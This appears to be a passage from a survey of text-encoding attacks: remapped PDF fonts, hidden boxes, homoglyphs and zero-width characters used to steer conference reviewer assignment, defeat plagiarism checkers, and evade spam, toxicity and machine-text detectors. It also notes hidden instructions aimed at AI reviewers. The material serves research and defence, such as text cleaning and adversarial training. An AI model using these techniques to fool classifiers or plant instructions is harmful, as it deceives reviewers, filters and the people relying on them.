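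An extractor that sorts letters by position avoids these tricks. But position doesn't always match reading order, especially on pages with sidebars, footnotes or several columns. Accessible PDFs therefore include a tree of tags that records the intended order for screen readers. According to the PDF Association's glossary, an author can set this order independently of the layout. An extractor that uses the tags can return the correct order for a complicated page, but only if whoever wrote them recorded the order truthfully.

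### Fonts with missing data

A font can also lack the information an extractor needs to identify its characters. The page looks normal because the viewer still has the shapes, but each extractor has to guess the characters in its own way.

Some of these guesses depend on glyph names. In a Type 3 font, each glyph is a small drawing with a name that the font's creator chooses. Liu and Ming built a Type 3 font with no ToUnicode map. Its codes 41, 42 and 43 draw A, B and C, but the glyphs' names refer to C, A and B. The page shows "ABC", while an extractor that relies on the names returns "CAB". Since the attacker chooses both the drawings and the names, this method can make the extractor return a chosen word, much as a false ToUnicode map can.

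Other cases involve composite fonts, which can hold the thousands of characters needed for languages such as Chinese. Several linked entries in the PDF define each of these fonts. Liu and Ming removed one entry at a time and found that viewers usually still displayed the text correctly, while extractors fell back on different rules. After one removal, some extractors read the stored bytes in pairs and returned Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead of English letters.

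Removing a PDF's font data can make an extractor fall back on reading bytes in pairs, which turns the word "attack" into three Chinese characters. Its six letters have the byte values 61, 74, 74, 61, 63 and 6B, which pair up as the code points 6174, 7461 and 636B. A word counter then misses the word. The original bytes and the extractor's fallback rule determine the replacement characters, so the attacker has little control over them. Removing font data is therefore better suited to deleting words than to adding chosen ones.

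Legitimate documents often lack font data. Liu and Ming found that software based on TeX, the typesetting system underneath LaTeX, often embeds Type 3 or subset fonts without a ToUnicode map. Rejecting all such files would exclude many academic papers, including old ones whose authors can no longer regenerate them. Extractors also differ in their wrong guesses, and each tends to repeat its own, so an attacker can submit a test file and use the returned text to infer which extractor a service probably uses.

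## Experiments on reviewer assignment and plagiarism checking

Large academic conferences receive thousands of papers, too many for the organisers to pick every reviewer by hand. Many use software that chooses reviewers by comparing each submission with their own publications. An author who changes the text the software reads can influence who reviews the paper. In 2017, Markwood and colleagues used remapped fonts to attack a system of this kind, and then a plagiarism checker and four search engines.

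### Remapped fonts against three kinds of service

Markwood and colleagues first attacked a replica of the reviewer assignment system used by INFOCOM, a conference on computer networks. They built the replica with 114 committee members from a well-known security conference and 2,094 of the members' recent papers, and kept another 100 papers for testing. The system uses latent semantic indexing, which compresses word counts into fewer dimensions based on which words tend to occur together. A paper and a reviewer match if they have similar positions in those dimensions.

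The attack starts with two lists of key words, meaning words that are uncommon in general but frequent in the given text. One list comes from the paper and the other from the target reviewer's publications, and both are sorted by frequency. The attacker pairs words that have the same rank on the two lists. For each pair, the PDF stores the reviewer's word and a remapped font displays the paper's word, so the extracted text contains the reviewer's key word in place of the paper's.

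More pairs usually need more fonts, because each font draws a stored letter in only one way. Markwood and colleagues report that masking enough words matched a paper to the chosen reviewer, and they also matched one paper to three reviewers at once.

A plagiarism checker compares the strings in a new document with those in documents it already holds. A student could copy a paper, store gibberish in the PDF and use a font that displays it as the copied words. The checker would then find no similarity. But a score of zero looks odd, because honest writing shares common phrases with other work. Markwood and colleagues therefore tried three ways of leaving part of the text unscrambled: sparing the most frequent letters, the most frequent words, or randomly chosen words.

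When common words are left unchanged, the sample sentence from the first section still appears on the page as "This paper shows that reviewing is attackable", while the checker might receive "This qbqfs tipxt that sfwjfxjoh is buubdlbcmf". The team applied the three methods to ten published papers, aiming for scores between 5 and 15% on Turnitin, a widely used commercial checker. They concluded that the attack made Turnitin ineffective. Ten papers are a small sample, and the result applies to Turnitin as it was in 2017. Anyone who copied a sentence out of such a PDF would also see the gibberish immediately.

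To test search engines, Markwood and colleagues masked whole documents. Any stored character could then need to appear as any letter, so they made one font for each glyph, about 84 in all. The font for "a" displays every stored character as an "a". They prepared versions of five well-known papers in which either the displayed text or the stored text was gibberish, and submitted them to Google, Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo. All four indexed the files, and each engine treated all five papers alike. The attack worked on Bing and DuckDuckGo, which kept the files. Yahoo! at first marked them as spam but later let them through. The attack failed on Google, which later removed the files.

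A later journal article, *Content Subversion Against 1 Information-Based Systems* (Xiong, 2025), reports a different outcome for Google, listing it among the search engines that indexed masked content. The article also extends the attack to QR codes and barcodes.

### How a topic model scores a reviewer

Eisenhofer and colleagues object that real assignment systems such as the Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS) do not use latent semantic indexing. Markwood and colleagues report that INFOCOM did, but TPMS was much more widespread. Its users included NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and the security conference ACM CCS. TPMS's code is not public, so Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked the open-source Autobid, which follows the same design. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, used Autobid to help assign reviewers in 2017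 and 2018.

Both systems use a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). A topic in this model is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A cryptography topic, for example, might give high probabilities to "cipher" and "key". LDA treats every document as a mixture of topics, where each word is generated by drawing a topic from the mixture and then drawing a word from that topic. Training finds the topics that best explain the words in a collection of real documents. The standard settings favour mixtures in which a few topics account for most of a document.

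When a new paper arrives, the model estimates its mixture from the word counts x. The result, Γ(x), is a short list of topic weights that add up to 1. The system does the same for A, the combined word counts of a reviewer's past papers, and multiplies the two lists together:

b = Γ(A)·Γ(x)

Here b is the reviewer's score for the paper. Suppose the only two topics are networking and cryptography, and the paper's weights on them are 0.8 and 0.2. Lee, who works mainly on networks, has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so Lee's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Patel, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, scores 0.32. If the author changes enough words to move the paper's weights to 0.3 and 0.7, Lee's score falls to 0.34 and Patel's rises to 0.62.

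| Reviewer | Topic weights | Score for the original paper (0.8, 0.2) | Score for the altered paper (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Patel | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Novak | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.66 |

Novak's row shows that adding cryptography words to match the paper to Patel also matches it to Novak, who ends up ranked above both Patel and Lee. If the paper gets only one reviewer, the attack removes Lee, but the paper goes to Novak instead of Patel. A real model has many more topics, and two cryptographers rarely share all their interests, so the attacker can avoid this problem by adding words that match Patel but not Novak.

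In the last step, the system assigns reviewers by looking for the set of pairings with the highest total score, while giving each paper the required number of reviewers and no reviewer too many papers.

### Searching in the word counts and in the file

Eisenhofer and colleagues' program first searches for a better set of word counts, ignoring how to produce them in the PDF. It finds the most typical words for each reviewer by combining the reviewer's topic weights with each topic's word probabilities. It then discards any word that is also typical of rivals ranked close to the target. Adding the remaining words should raise the target more than the rivals. Removing words typical of the rivals but not of the target has a similar effect.

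The program tries many such additions and removals, scores the results with the assignment system, and continues from several of the more promising ones. It must use trial and error because LDA gives no formula for the direction in which to change the counts, whereas in many attacks on neural networks the attacker can calculate how a small change in the input affects the output. Each word also has only a small effect on the topic weights, so the attacker must change many words.

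The second stage tries to make these changes in the paper's LaTeX source. The program has six kinds of edit.

| Edit | Can add words | Can remove words |
|---|---|---|
| New entries in the bibliography | Yes | No |
| Synonyms | Yes | Yes |
| Spelling mistakes | No | Yes |
| Sentences from a language model | Yes | No |
| Homoglyphs | No | Yes |
| Hidden boxes of alternative text | Yes | Yes |

Among the visible edits, the added bibliography entries are mostly real publications that contain the wanted words, and the synonyms come from a model trained on 11,770 security papers. The program uses common misspellings such as "appearence" where it can, and swaps or deletes letters only when no common mistake fits. It puts generated sentences at the end of the related-work or discussion section. These aren't always plausible, but the team expects a real attacker to polish them by hand.

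Only the hidden box can produce exactly the word counts that the search selects. A new reference, for example, adds its authors' names and the rest of its title along with the wanted word. Some changes are impossible, such as when a word occurs only where LaTeX doesn't allow the edit. The program therefore extracts the text again after each round of edits, counts the words and resumes the search from those counts. It also drops changes that the file doesn't permit from the search.

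With all six kinds of edit available, the success rate rose from 77.13% without repeated rounds to 100% after going back and forth enough times. Side effects sometimes helped. A reference added for one word could push the target reviewer further up the ranking because a co-author's name or another word in the title also pointed to that reviewer.

### Results with full knowledge of the system

The main experiment simulated the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy with its real committee of 165 reviewers. Eisenhofer and colleagues represented each reviewer by 20 published papers. The submissions were 32 papers that the conference had accepted and that had public LaTeX source. Each submission went to the five reviewers with the highest scores.

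The attacker aimed to select a reviewer ranked sixth to tenth, reject one of the top five, or do both at once. The team considered only reviewers near the top of the ranking because a cryptographer assigned to a paper on an unrelated subject would raise suspicion. They tried 100 combinations of paper and reviewers for each goal and repeated the experiments on eight separately trained topic models.

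When the attacker had complete access to the system, 99.7% of the attacks succeeded, and the search typically took about seven minutes. This success rate relies on hidden boxes, which can make any change the search produces. Selecting a reviewer took about 704 changed words, rejecting one took about 1,032, and doing both took 2,059. The papers averaged 7,649 words, so selection changed roughly 9% of the text and rejection 13%. Rejection is harder because a high-scoring reviewer shares many topics with other high-scoring reviewers.

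The attacks varied widely around these typical values. The easiest changed 9 words and the hardest 22,621, nearly three times the length of an average paper. Only hidden text could hold that many additions unnoticed. Choosing all five reviewers was much harder than choosing one. It took a median of 5,968 changed words and worked in 65% of cases.

To test whether the search mattered, Eisenhofer and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods. One repeatedly sampled words from the target reviewer's topics, and the other copied words from papers that already matched the reviewer. They succeeded in 92.2% and 91.1% of cases, but the first needed more than twice as many changes as the search and the second more than four times as many for selecting a reviewer. An attacker with hidden boxes could therefore use a simpler method, while the search matters more to someone who wants to change as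 little as possible.

The results also held for another committee, in a simulation of the 2020 USENIX Security Symposium with 120 reviewers and 24 papers, where the success rate was 99.62%. The rate stayed at 98% or higher when the team varied the committee size from 100 to 500.

Attacks that used only visible edits succeeded much less often. Eisenhofer and colleagues limited these edits to 30 bibliography entries, 25 synonyms, 20 spelling mistakes and about 10 requested words in generated sentences. Within these limits, 40.75% of attacks succeeded. Quadrupling the limits raised the rate to 67.13%, and adding hidden boxes brought it to nearly 100%. The tests covered only targets that needed no more than 1,000 changed words, so the rate for all targets would probably be lower than 40.75%.

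Homoglyphs come between these extremes, because they cannot add the target reviewer's vocabulary.

Visible edits may worry conference organisers more than homoglyphs and hidden boxes. Eisenhofer and colleagues expect dishonest authors to prefer adding a few references and typing errors, because such changes are possible to explain away. These edits also still work after a switch from text extraction to OCR, which stopped the homoglyphs and hidden boxes.

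### Results without access to the system

A real author can't query the conference's topic model, but the names of the programme committee members are often public, and so are their papers. Eisenhofer and colleagues gave a second attacker only this information. This attacker collects the members' papers, trains a substitute model on them and uses that model to prepare the submission.

Training an LDA model involves random choices, so two models trained on the same papers can rank reviewers differently. A submission tuned to one model may therefore fail on another. To counter this, the attacker trains several substitute models and searches for changes that work on all of them.

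With up to eight substitutes, the attack selected a reviewer in up to 90% of cases and rejected one in up to 81%. However, the median number of changed words rose from 1,990 with one substitute to 7,556 with eight, about as many words as an average paper contains. The team used hidden boxes throughout this part of the study, and visible edits could hardly accommodate that many changes.

Another test ran 100 altered papers through eight assignment systems. The attack succeeded on at least four systems for 96% of the papers, but on all eight for only 34%. An author who submits once to an unknown system would therefore have a good chance of success, but no guarantee of it.

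The attacker did not need to know which papers the conference had used for training. The success rate was 78.0% when the substitute models were trained on the same papers as the real system and 82.8% when they had no training papers in common. Models trained on identical papers differed about as much as models trained on different ones, so a set of changes that worked on all the substitutes was robust enough to tolerate different training papers too.

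### Whether readers noticed

Eisenhofer and colleagues also asked 21 security researchers to read papers from the experiment, 12 of them altered and 9 original. Each person chose one paper by topic, without knowing that some had been changed, and wrote a short review. The team then asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that an automated system had manipulated the paper. Participants could not revise their reviews after seeing this question.

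Nobody gave a 5. One reader gave an altered paper a 4, but did so because of missing references and repetition, neither of which came from the attack. Two readers suspected original papers. The ratings for organisation, writing and formatting were similar for both groups.

The study covered homoglyphs and visible edits but left out hidden boxes, since a reader of the page cannot see them. It therefore tested the limited attack that had a 40.75% success rate with visible edits, and provides little evidence about the one that reached 99.7%. A person might still find a hidden box by copying a paragraph, searching the document or listening to it with a screen reader. The study also had only 21 participants, 7 of whom had never written a review.

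### Limits of the simulation

Eisenhofer and colleagues' simulation assigns every paper to the reviewers with the highest scores. At a real conference, other papers compete for the same reviewers, some reviewers have conflicts of interest, and many can state which papers they want. A further simulation partly addressed this by adding 200 to 1,000 competing submissions and having each reviewer take ten papers. The success rate fell slightly as submissions increased. An attacker can compensate by raising the target reviewer's score further above the rest, which takes more changes.

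Simulating Autobid also doesn't show how well the attack would work on TPMS, whose code the team could not inspect. We can't predict from results on LDA how the attack would affect newer matchers, which use neural networks to represent a whole passage. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe LDA as comparatively robust, because changing a few words can be enough to mislead a neural network. They told the developers of Autobid and TPMS about their findings.

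### Matching with learned embeddings

Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, tested one of these newer matchers, SPECTER, a neural network that turns a paper into an embedding of 768 numbers. It is trained to give two papers similar embeddings when one cites the other, so papers on related subjects get similar embeddings. The similarity between two papers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is highest when the embeddings point in the same direction.

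The system compares a submission with each paper in the reviewer's profile and takes either the average or the highest similarity. If a reviewer's three papers have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 to a submission, the average is 0.7 and the highest is 0.9. Many conferences let reviewers choose which papers appear in their profiles, so a dishonest reviewer can delete the two less similar papers and score 0.9 with either method.

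Hsieh and colleagues assume that an author and a reviewer work together, whereas the author in the earlier studies could act alone. The reviewer keeps only the paper most similar to the submission. The author then revises the abstract in ordinary, visible English, adding up to ten keywords from the reviewer's paper and at least one sentence on its theme.

The keywords raised the similarity even when they had a different meaning in the altered abstract. One reviewer's paper used "manifold", "discrepancy" and "flow" as technical terms. The altered abstract used all three in everyday senses, for example in the statement that the importance of privacy had increased "manifold". Together with the reduced profile, these changes moved the reviewer from 101st place to 3rd.

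The experiment used 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023. Most tests began with a reviewer ranked 101st, which is a hard starting point because OpenReview, the platform many of these conferences use, sets the score to zero for anyone below 100th. When people edited the abstracts and checked that they still made sense, the attack moved the reviewer into the top five in 92% of 25 cases. When a language model made the edits without supervision, the success rate was 93% across 300 cases. For reviewers who started in 1,001st place, the rate was 67%.

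Hsieh and colleagues contrast their 92% success rate with the less than 70% that Eisenhofer and colleagues achieved without PDF tricks. Much of the difference comes from the reviewer's help. Deleting papers from the reviewer's profile, without changing the abstract, reached the top five in 41% of cases. When the reviewer had to keep the whole profile, changing the abstract succeeded in 32% of cases under averaging and 49% under the highest-similarity rule. These rates are closer to the earlier 40.75%, although that study started with reviewers who already ranked in the top ten.

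An attacker can also test an attack in advance on the previous year's reviewers. NeurIPS publishes its list of reviewers, and results on the 2022 list predicted results in 2023 well. The correlation between the two sets of rankings ranged from 0.62 to 0.93, depending on the starting position.

The altered abstracts attracted more complaints than the hidden edits could have. Fifty-eight researchers wrote 116 short reviews without knowing the purpose of the study. They judged the abstract inconsistent with the paper in 24.2% of reviews of altered papers, against 6.3% of reviews of control papers, whose abstracts a language model had only paraphrased, but nobody suspected manipulation. Software wrote all the altered abstracts without human supervision, so a careful author could probably remove some of the oddities.

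### What the matcher reads

SPECTER matching also defeats the PDF manipulation that accounted for most of the earlier attacks' effectiveness. The software computes the embedding from the title and abstract that authors type into a web form, not from the PDF's text, so a remapped font or hidden box in the file can't change it. Lookalike or invisible characters might still pass through the form, but Hsieh and colleagues tested only visible wording.

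Some venues now rely less on reviewers' preferences and more on text matching to assign papers. Hsieh and colleagues report that the computer-vision conference CVPR and the language-processing venue ACL Rolling Review stopped asking reviewers to bid for papers because dishonest groups could abuse the bids. They also list NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the journal TMLR as users of SPECTER, which was also a default model on OpenReview.

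This account dates from December 2024, with later revisions, and may not describe a conference in 2026. After Hsieh and colleagues reported the weakness, the platform introduced safeguards, which a major AI conference has used. The study's recommendations include a minimum number of papers in each profile, less reliance on the single highest similarity and some randomness in the assignment. Longer profiles lowered the attack's success rate, but they also make it harder for honest reviewers to show that their interests have changed.

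Submission platforms still extract text from PDFs for other purposes. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) include these platforms among the systems vulnerable to files whose extracted content differs from the visible page. Hidden instructions to AI reviewers also rely on this extracted text, but they are meant to change the verdict rather than the choice of reviewer.

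## Experiments on text classifiers

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary messages, toxic and harmless comments, or human and machine writing. Most classifiers produce a score and compare it with a threshold, so an attacker only has to move the score across that threshold. Classifiers are also easy to experiment on, because a researcher can take a text that the classifier labels correctly, change its encoding without changing how it looks, and run the classifier again.

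### Early tests on machine-written text

Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, tested homoglyphs against software that detects text written by language models. Their main target was a detector based on RoBERTa, which they tested on 5,000 texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They measured recall, the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches. In the first experiment, they replaced 1.5% of the characters in each text.

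| Letters replaced | Replacement | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.44% |
| a and e | Cyrillic lookalikes | 13.57% |
| e | Cyrillic lookalike | 16.11% |
| e | é | 18.11% |
| a | Cyrillic lookalike | 20.40% |
| c | Cyrillic lookalike | 36.94% |
| p | Cyrillic lookalike | 42.25% |

Replacing vowels worked much better than replacing the same number of consonants. This may be because "a" and "e" occur in many of the most common English words, such as "the" and "are", so a swap is more likely to alter a word the detector relies on. When Wolff and Wolff replaced every "a" and "e", recall fell to 0.26%.

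Visible changes also made the classifiers perform much worse. The accented é, which is easy to see, worked almost as well as the Cyrillic letter. Common misspellings in 5% of the words reduced recall to 22.68%.

To find out why, Wolff and Wolff measured how well a small version of GPT-2 could predict the texts. The model ranks possible next words from most to least likely, so a text is predictable if its words have a low average rank. The average rank was 14 for machine-written text, 128 for human text and 371 for machine-written text with homoglyphs, so the altered text was less predictable than human writing. Wolff and Wolff conclude that the detector had learned to recognise machine-written text and treated everything else as human, including text that no person would normally type.

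The same changes worked on GROVER, another detector, in a test of only 20 texts. It confidently labeled 19 of the originals as machine-written, but only 3 of the altered versions.

### Zero-width characters and vocabulary

In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) studied how zero-width characters affect different kinds of classifier. They trained six models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using a collection of 1.6 million tweets. They then made two altered versions of about 75,000 negative tweets, one with a single zero-width space in the middle of each negative word and the other with a zero-width space between every pair of adjacent letters in those words.

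The table gives the share of negative tweets that each of the four neural networks misclassified as positive. The networks differed in whether they processed words or characters, and in whether they dropped unknown items or replaced them with an unknown token.

| Unit | Unknown items | Original | One per negative word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Dropped | 6.93% | 37.75% | 37.19% |
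| Words | Replaced | 6.25% | 37.29% | 36.62% |
| Characters | Replaced | 7.57% | 12.53% | 21.34% |
| Characters | Dropped | 5.27% | 3.72% | 3.72% |

One zero-width space is enough to make a word unknown to a word-based model, so adding more makes no difference. A character-based model still receives every letter, but each unknown token adds noise, so the error rate rises with the number of insertions. A model that drops unknown characters recovers the original tweet, so the attack fails. Its error rate should therefore have stayed the same, but it fell from 5.27% to 3.72%, so the figures for the original tweets may come from a slightly different set.

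Even the word-based models classified more than 60% of the altered tweets correctly. Pajola and Conti suggest that a tweet's tone often depends on a sequence of words, so some of the tone remains when the most negative words are gone. The other two models were simpler linear classifiers, and their error rates rose to between 27% and 30% with the heavier insertion.

Pajola and Conti altered 1,094 hateful sentences and sent them to 12 commercial services run by Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The changes affected 11 of the services, 8 of them strongly. Microsoft's sentiment analyser gave the original sentences a median negativity score of 0.95 out of 1. The median fell to 0.24 with one zero-width space per negative word and to 0.05 with one between all letters. Amazon's sentiment analyser gave a median of 0.86 for both the original and the altered sentences. The median score from Perspective,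 Google's toxicity detector, fell only from 0.95 to 0.83. Pajola and Conti suspect that the more resistant services process single characters and discard the ones they don't recognise.

Google Translate translated an altered "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". Pajola and Conti had not aimed for that translation, and they point out that the attacker has little control over the result.

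### Searching for the best changes

Pajola and Conti placed the characters by a fixed rule, whereas Boucher and colleagues used a program to search for the most damaging positions. The program starts with 32 randomly altered versions of a text, submits them to the model and scores the outputs. It then combines features of different versions, keeps a new version if it scores at least as well as the one it would replace, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. The search queries the model hundreds of times per text.

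The experiments tested homoglyphs, invisible characters, reorderings and deletions separately, with up to five changes per text. These changes differ in size, since a homoglyph replaces one character, a deletion adds two, and a reordering adds ten.

| Task | Model | Texts | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English to French | Facebook's Fairseq | 500 | Quality fell further with each added change |
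| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's open-source classifier | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it | RoBERTa | 100 | Produced the attacker's chosen answer in up to 80.0% of cases |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | BERT | 500 | Produced the chosen label in up to 90.2% of cases |
| Recognising emotions | DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | 500 | Produced the chosen label in up to 79.2% of cases |

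The last three results are for five changes, and they look stronger than they are. In the RoBERTa test, the attacker aimed for each of the three possible answers in turn, including the correct one, so a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no changes. In the test on names, an attempt counted as a success if at least one word received the chosen label.

Boucher and colleagues report that a single change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and that three changes could make most models functionally useless. They also attacked Perspective and Google's and Microsoft's translation services, using smaller samples of 20 to 50 sentences.

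The study's most striking example is the sentence "You are a coward and a fool." IBM's classifier rated it 96.8% toxic in its original form and 8.2% toxic after five deletions, each of which inserts an extra letter and a backspace. Together they added ten characters to the 28-character sentence. This is only one short sentence, and the example doesn't involve homoglyphs.

With ten invisible changes, the attacks fooled RoBERTa about as often as five earlier methods that used visible misspellings or synonyms.

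### Spam messages on real phones

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, checked whether altered text messages survive delivery, because a laboratory test can give a model a string that would never reach it in practice. They sent ten messages of each type from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and an iPhone, over both SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact and displayed correctly. Reordering failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character before the message left the phone.

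They then tested spam filters on 300 spam messages, which they altered with code published by Boucher and colleagues. The filters included three phone apps, public models from Hugging Face, and models that the team trained on 67,010 messages from 2012 to 2024. The table shows the share of spam that some of these filters caught.

| Filter | Original | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
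| Mezo (phone app) | 89.6% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (phone app) | 78.5% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (phone app) | 79.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| RoBERTa (public model) | 99.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| DistilBERT (public model) | 97.7% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| BERT (team's model) | 99.0% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network (team's model) | 93.9% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| fastText, a fast classifier based on word vectors (team's model) | 96.9% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
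| Linear classifier using word counts (team's model) | 76.8% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The word-count classifier caught the same share of spam under both kinds of change. One would expect this if nearly every altered word fell outside its vocabulary, since the classifier then can't count the word, however the attacker altered it.

The results for the phone apps matter most in practice because they include any cleaning the apps do. All three apps missed more than half of the altered spam. Salman and colleagues found that a visible edit, putting an ordinary space inside common spam words, worked nearly as well, with the apps catching between 47.3% and 54.8% of the messages. But their BERT model caught at least 94.1% of the messages with visible edits, so using homoglyphs instead helped the attacker much more against BERT than against the apps.

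The team sent its spam from a newly registered SIM card so that the sender's history would not affect the result. In ordinary use, a filter may also check the sender's number and any links, and the phone network has its own filters. A message that gets past the text classifier can still fail one of these checks.

### A detector that was harder to fool

In October 2026, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* revisited the question that Wolff and Wolff had studied, again with a detector based on RoBERTa. This detector was trained on M4, a collection of human and machine-written texts. The machine-written texts came mostly from Bloomz, an open language model. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that the detector missed and its average score, where 1 means certainly machine-written.

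| Characters replaced | Average number of swaps | Texts missed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

The average score is almost the same as the share of texts still detected. At 10%, for example, the detector caught 68% of the texts and its average score was 0.682. This suggests that most texts' scores either stayed near 1 or dropped almost to 0. About three-fifths of the texts apparently kept a high score however many letters changed, which would explain why the detection rate levels off.

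This detector was much harder to fool than the one in the 2020 study, which missed 86% of texts after only 1.5% of the characters were changed. Text length may partly explain the difference. Judging by the swap counts, the 2026 texts averaged about 300 characters, so changing 5% meant roughly 15 swaps. An example text in the 2020 study is several paragraphs long, and changing 1.5% of it would take about twice as many swaps. The 2020 experiment also concentrated on the two most effective letters.

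The 2026 detector was also more likely to label a text machine-written. At its normal threshold, it wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. A detector with this bias is hard to evade but of little use. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of the machine-written texts. Recall on altered text can therefore be misleading without the false-alarm rate.

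Asking a language model to make the text sound more human was less effective at evading the detector than using homoglyphs. The detector still caught 95% of the samples after three rounds of rewriting.

### Hiding an author's style

Software can also compare writing styles to identify an author, for instance by counting common words or short sequences of letters. Homoglyphs interfere with these counts, so someone who wants to remain anonymous might use them.

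*Hijacking Text Heritage* tested a tool that checks whether two texts have the same author. The experiment altered one letter per word in a growing share of the words, and the tool began to fail when the share reached 37.5%. But the test used only one eight-word sentence, "Privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful." The threshold was therefore three altered words, or 3 of the sentence's 52 characters. From this, the paper estimates that an author would need to alter about 38 words out of 101 in a longer text. One sentence can't support that estimate, because it contains very little of anyone's style.

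Swapping vowels worked about as well as swapping consonants in this test, unlike in the experiments by Wolff and Wolff. If the tool compares whole words, swapping any letter prevents a match.

A follow-up, *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026), moved from checking one author to choosing among several. Dilworth trained a classifier on eight texts by three writers and tested it on fifteen altered versions of an essay by one of them, Eric Hughes. The versions combined four methods in different ways: translating the essay into other languages and back, paraphrasing it, having a language model rewrite it in another voice, and what Dilworth calls injection, which confused the classifier most.

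It is hard to say how much of this result came from homoglyphs. Injection combined them with zero-width characters and British spellings, and it altered as much of the text as possible. The training texts were also unbalanced, since five of the eight were by Hughes and one was the original version of the test essay. Dilworth acknowledges that any of several ordinary cleaning steps could neutralise the method.

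### Scrambled text inside a PDF

*Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* attacked ArguGPT, a RoBERTa-large detector of machine-written essays, using 1,000 essays by people and language models. Without changing any characters, it stored the letters of each essay in random order in a PDF and gave each letter its correct position on the page, so the PDF looked normal.

The detector's accuracy fell from 93.6% on normal PDFs to 50.4% on scrambled ones. Its F1 score fell from 0.938 to 0, which means that it missed every machine-written essay and that all of its correct answers were for human ones. Like the detector in the 2020 study, it appears to have treated unfamiliar text as human.

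The attack should fail if the extractor sorts text by position, as pdftotext does by default. The scrambled output is also gibberish, so even a simple check for recognisable words would reveal that something was wrong.

### Why the results vary so much

Differences between tokenisers seem to explain much of the variation in how invisible characters affect classifiers. Boucher and colleagues found that these characters worked against RoBERTa but had no effect on BERT, DistilBERT or IBM's toxicity classifier. The team thinks the unaffected models' tokenisers probably ignored the characters, although the models might also have encountered them in training. The SMS results are similar, with a large fall for RoBERTa and small ones for DistilBERT and the team's BERT model. RoBERTa was probably more vulnerable because its tokeniser works on bytes.

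However, a model's type isn't a reliable guide to its vulnerability. Two public spam filters based on BERT each lost about 20 percentage points to invisible characters. Developers can clean text before it reaches the tokeniser or choose different settings, so models with the same name may receive different input from the same text.

Homoglyphs are harder to ignore because each one replaces a real letter. If a tokeniser drops the Cyrillic letter from "[U+0430]ttack", the model receives "ttack". Either the software has to restore the Latin letter, or the model has to learn what the lookalike stands for.

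Results also depend on how researchers choose the changes. Wolff and Wolff placed theirs at random, so their figures describe an attacker who knows nothing about the detector's reaction to a particular text. The search by Boucher and colleagues comes closer to the worst case, but it could be impractical against a service that limits queries. Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, also used a search, based on importance, to choose which characters to replace. They tested it on three models and five tasks related to misinformation.

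Combining classifiers can help because they fail on different messages. Salman and colleagues tested a group of seven public models on spam with homoglyphs. The group caught only 24.7% of the spam when a majority had to flag a message, but 83.4% when one vote was enough. With the one-vote rule, however, one model's error can block a legitimate message.

The largest omission in most of these experiments is text cleaning. The researchers usually passed the altered string straight to the model, but a deployed service may first remove invisible characters or replace lookalikes. In the October 2026 study, replacing lookalikes with Latin letters reduced the share of missed texts from 41% to 2%. A service could also treat any word that mixes alphabets as suspicious, and homoglyphs would then make spam easier to catch.

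*Hijacking Text Heritage* summarizes a test from the RAID benchmark in which every character that had an indistinguishable lookalike was replaced with it. It reports that performance fell by only 0.3% for GPTZero but by an average of 40.6% across the other detectors. GPTZero may clean its input, or it may have learned to handle homoglyphs in training.

### Learning to read lookalikes

Even a fairly small model can learn to handle homoglyphs if its training data include them. Salman and colleagues altered 10% of the spam in their training data, using all the methods in their study, and retrained BERT. The share of homoglyph spam it caught rose from 41.3% to 99.5%, while its false-alarm rate on ordinary messages rose from 0.30% to 0.82%.

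The improvement was smaller when the training data contained only inserted letters and invisible characters. BERT then caught 79.7% of the homoglyph spam, although it handled most other unfamiliar edits almost as well as the fully trained version. Training on one kind of hidden change therefore helps against another, but leaves a gap that an attacker could use.

Large language models may recognize words written with homoglyphs without special training, as chatbots often did in the 2026 study of homework questions. But that study tested whether chatbots could understand a question. We can't infer from it how often a large language model would correctly classify altered spam or toxic comments, because a model can recover the words and still misclassify the message.

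## Measurements of search engines, PDF tools and AI services

Tests on finished products include any text cleaning the company does, but researchers usually can't see inside the product. They can only submit a page, a file or a question and study the output. This approach, called black-box testing, is better at showing whether an attack works than at explaining why.

### Hiding pages and steering searches

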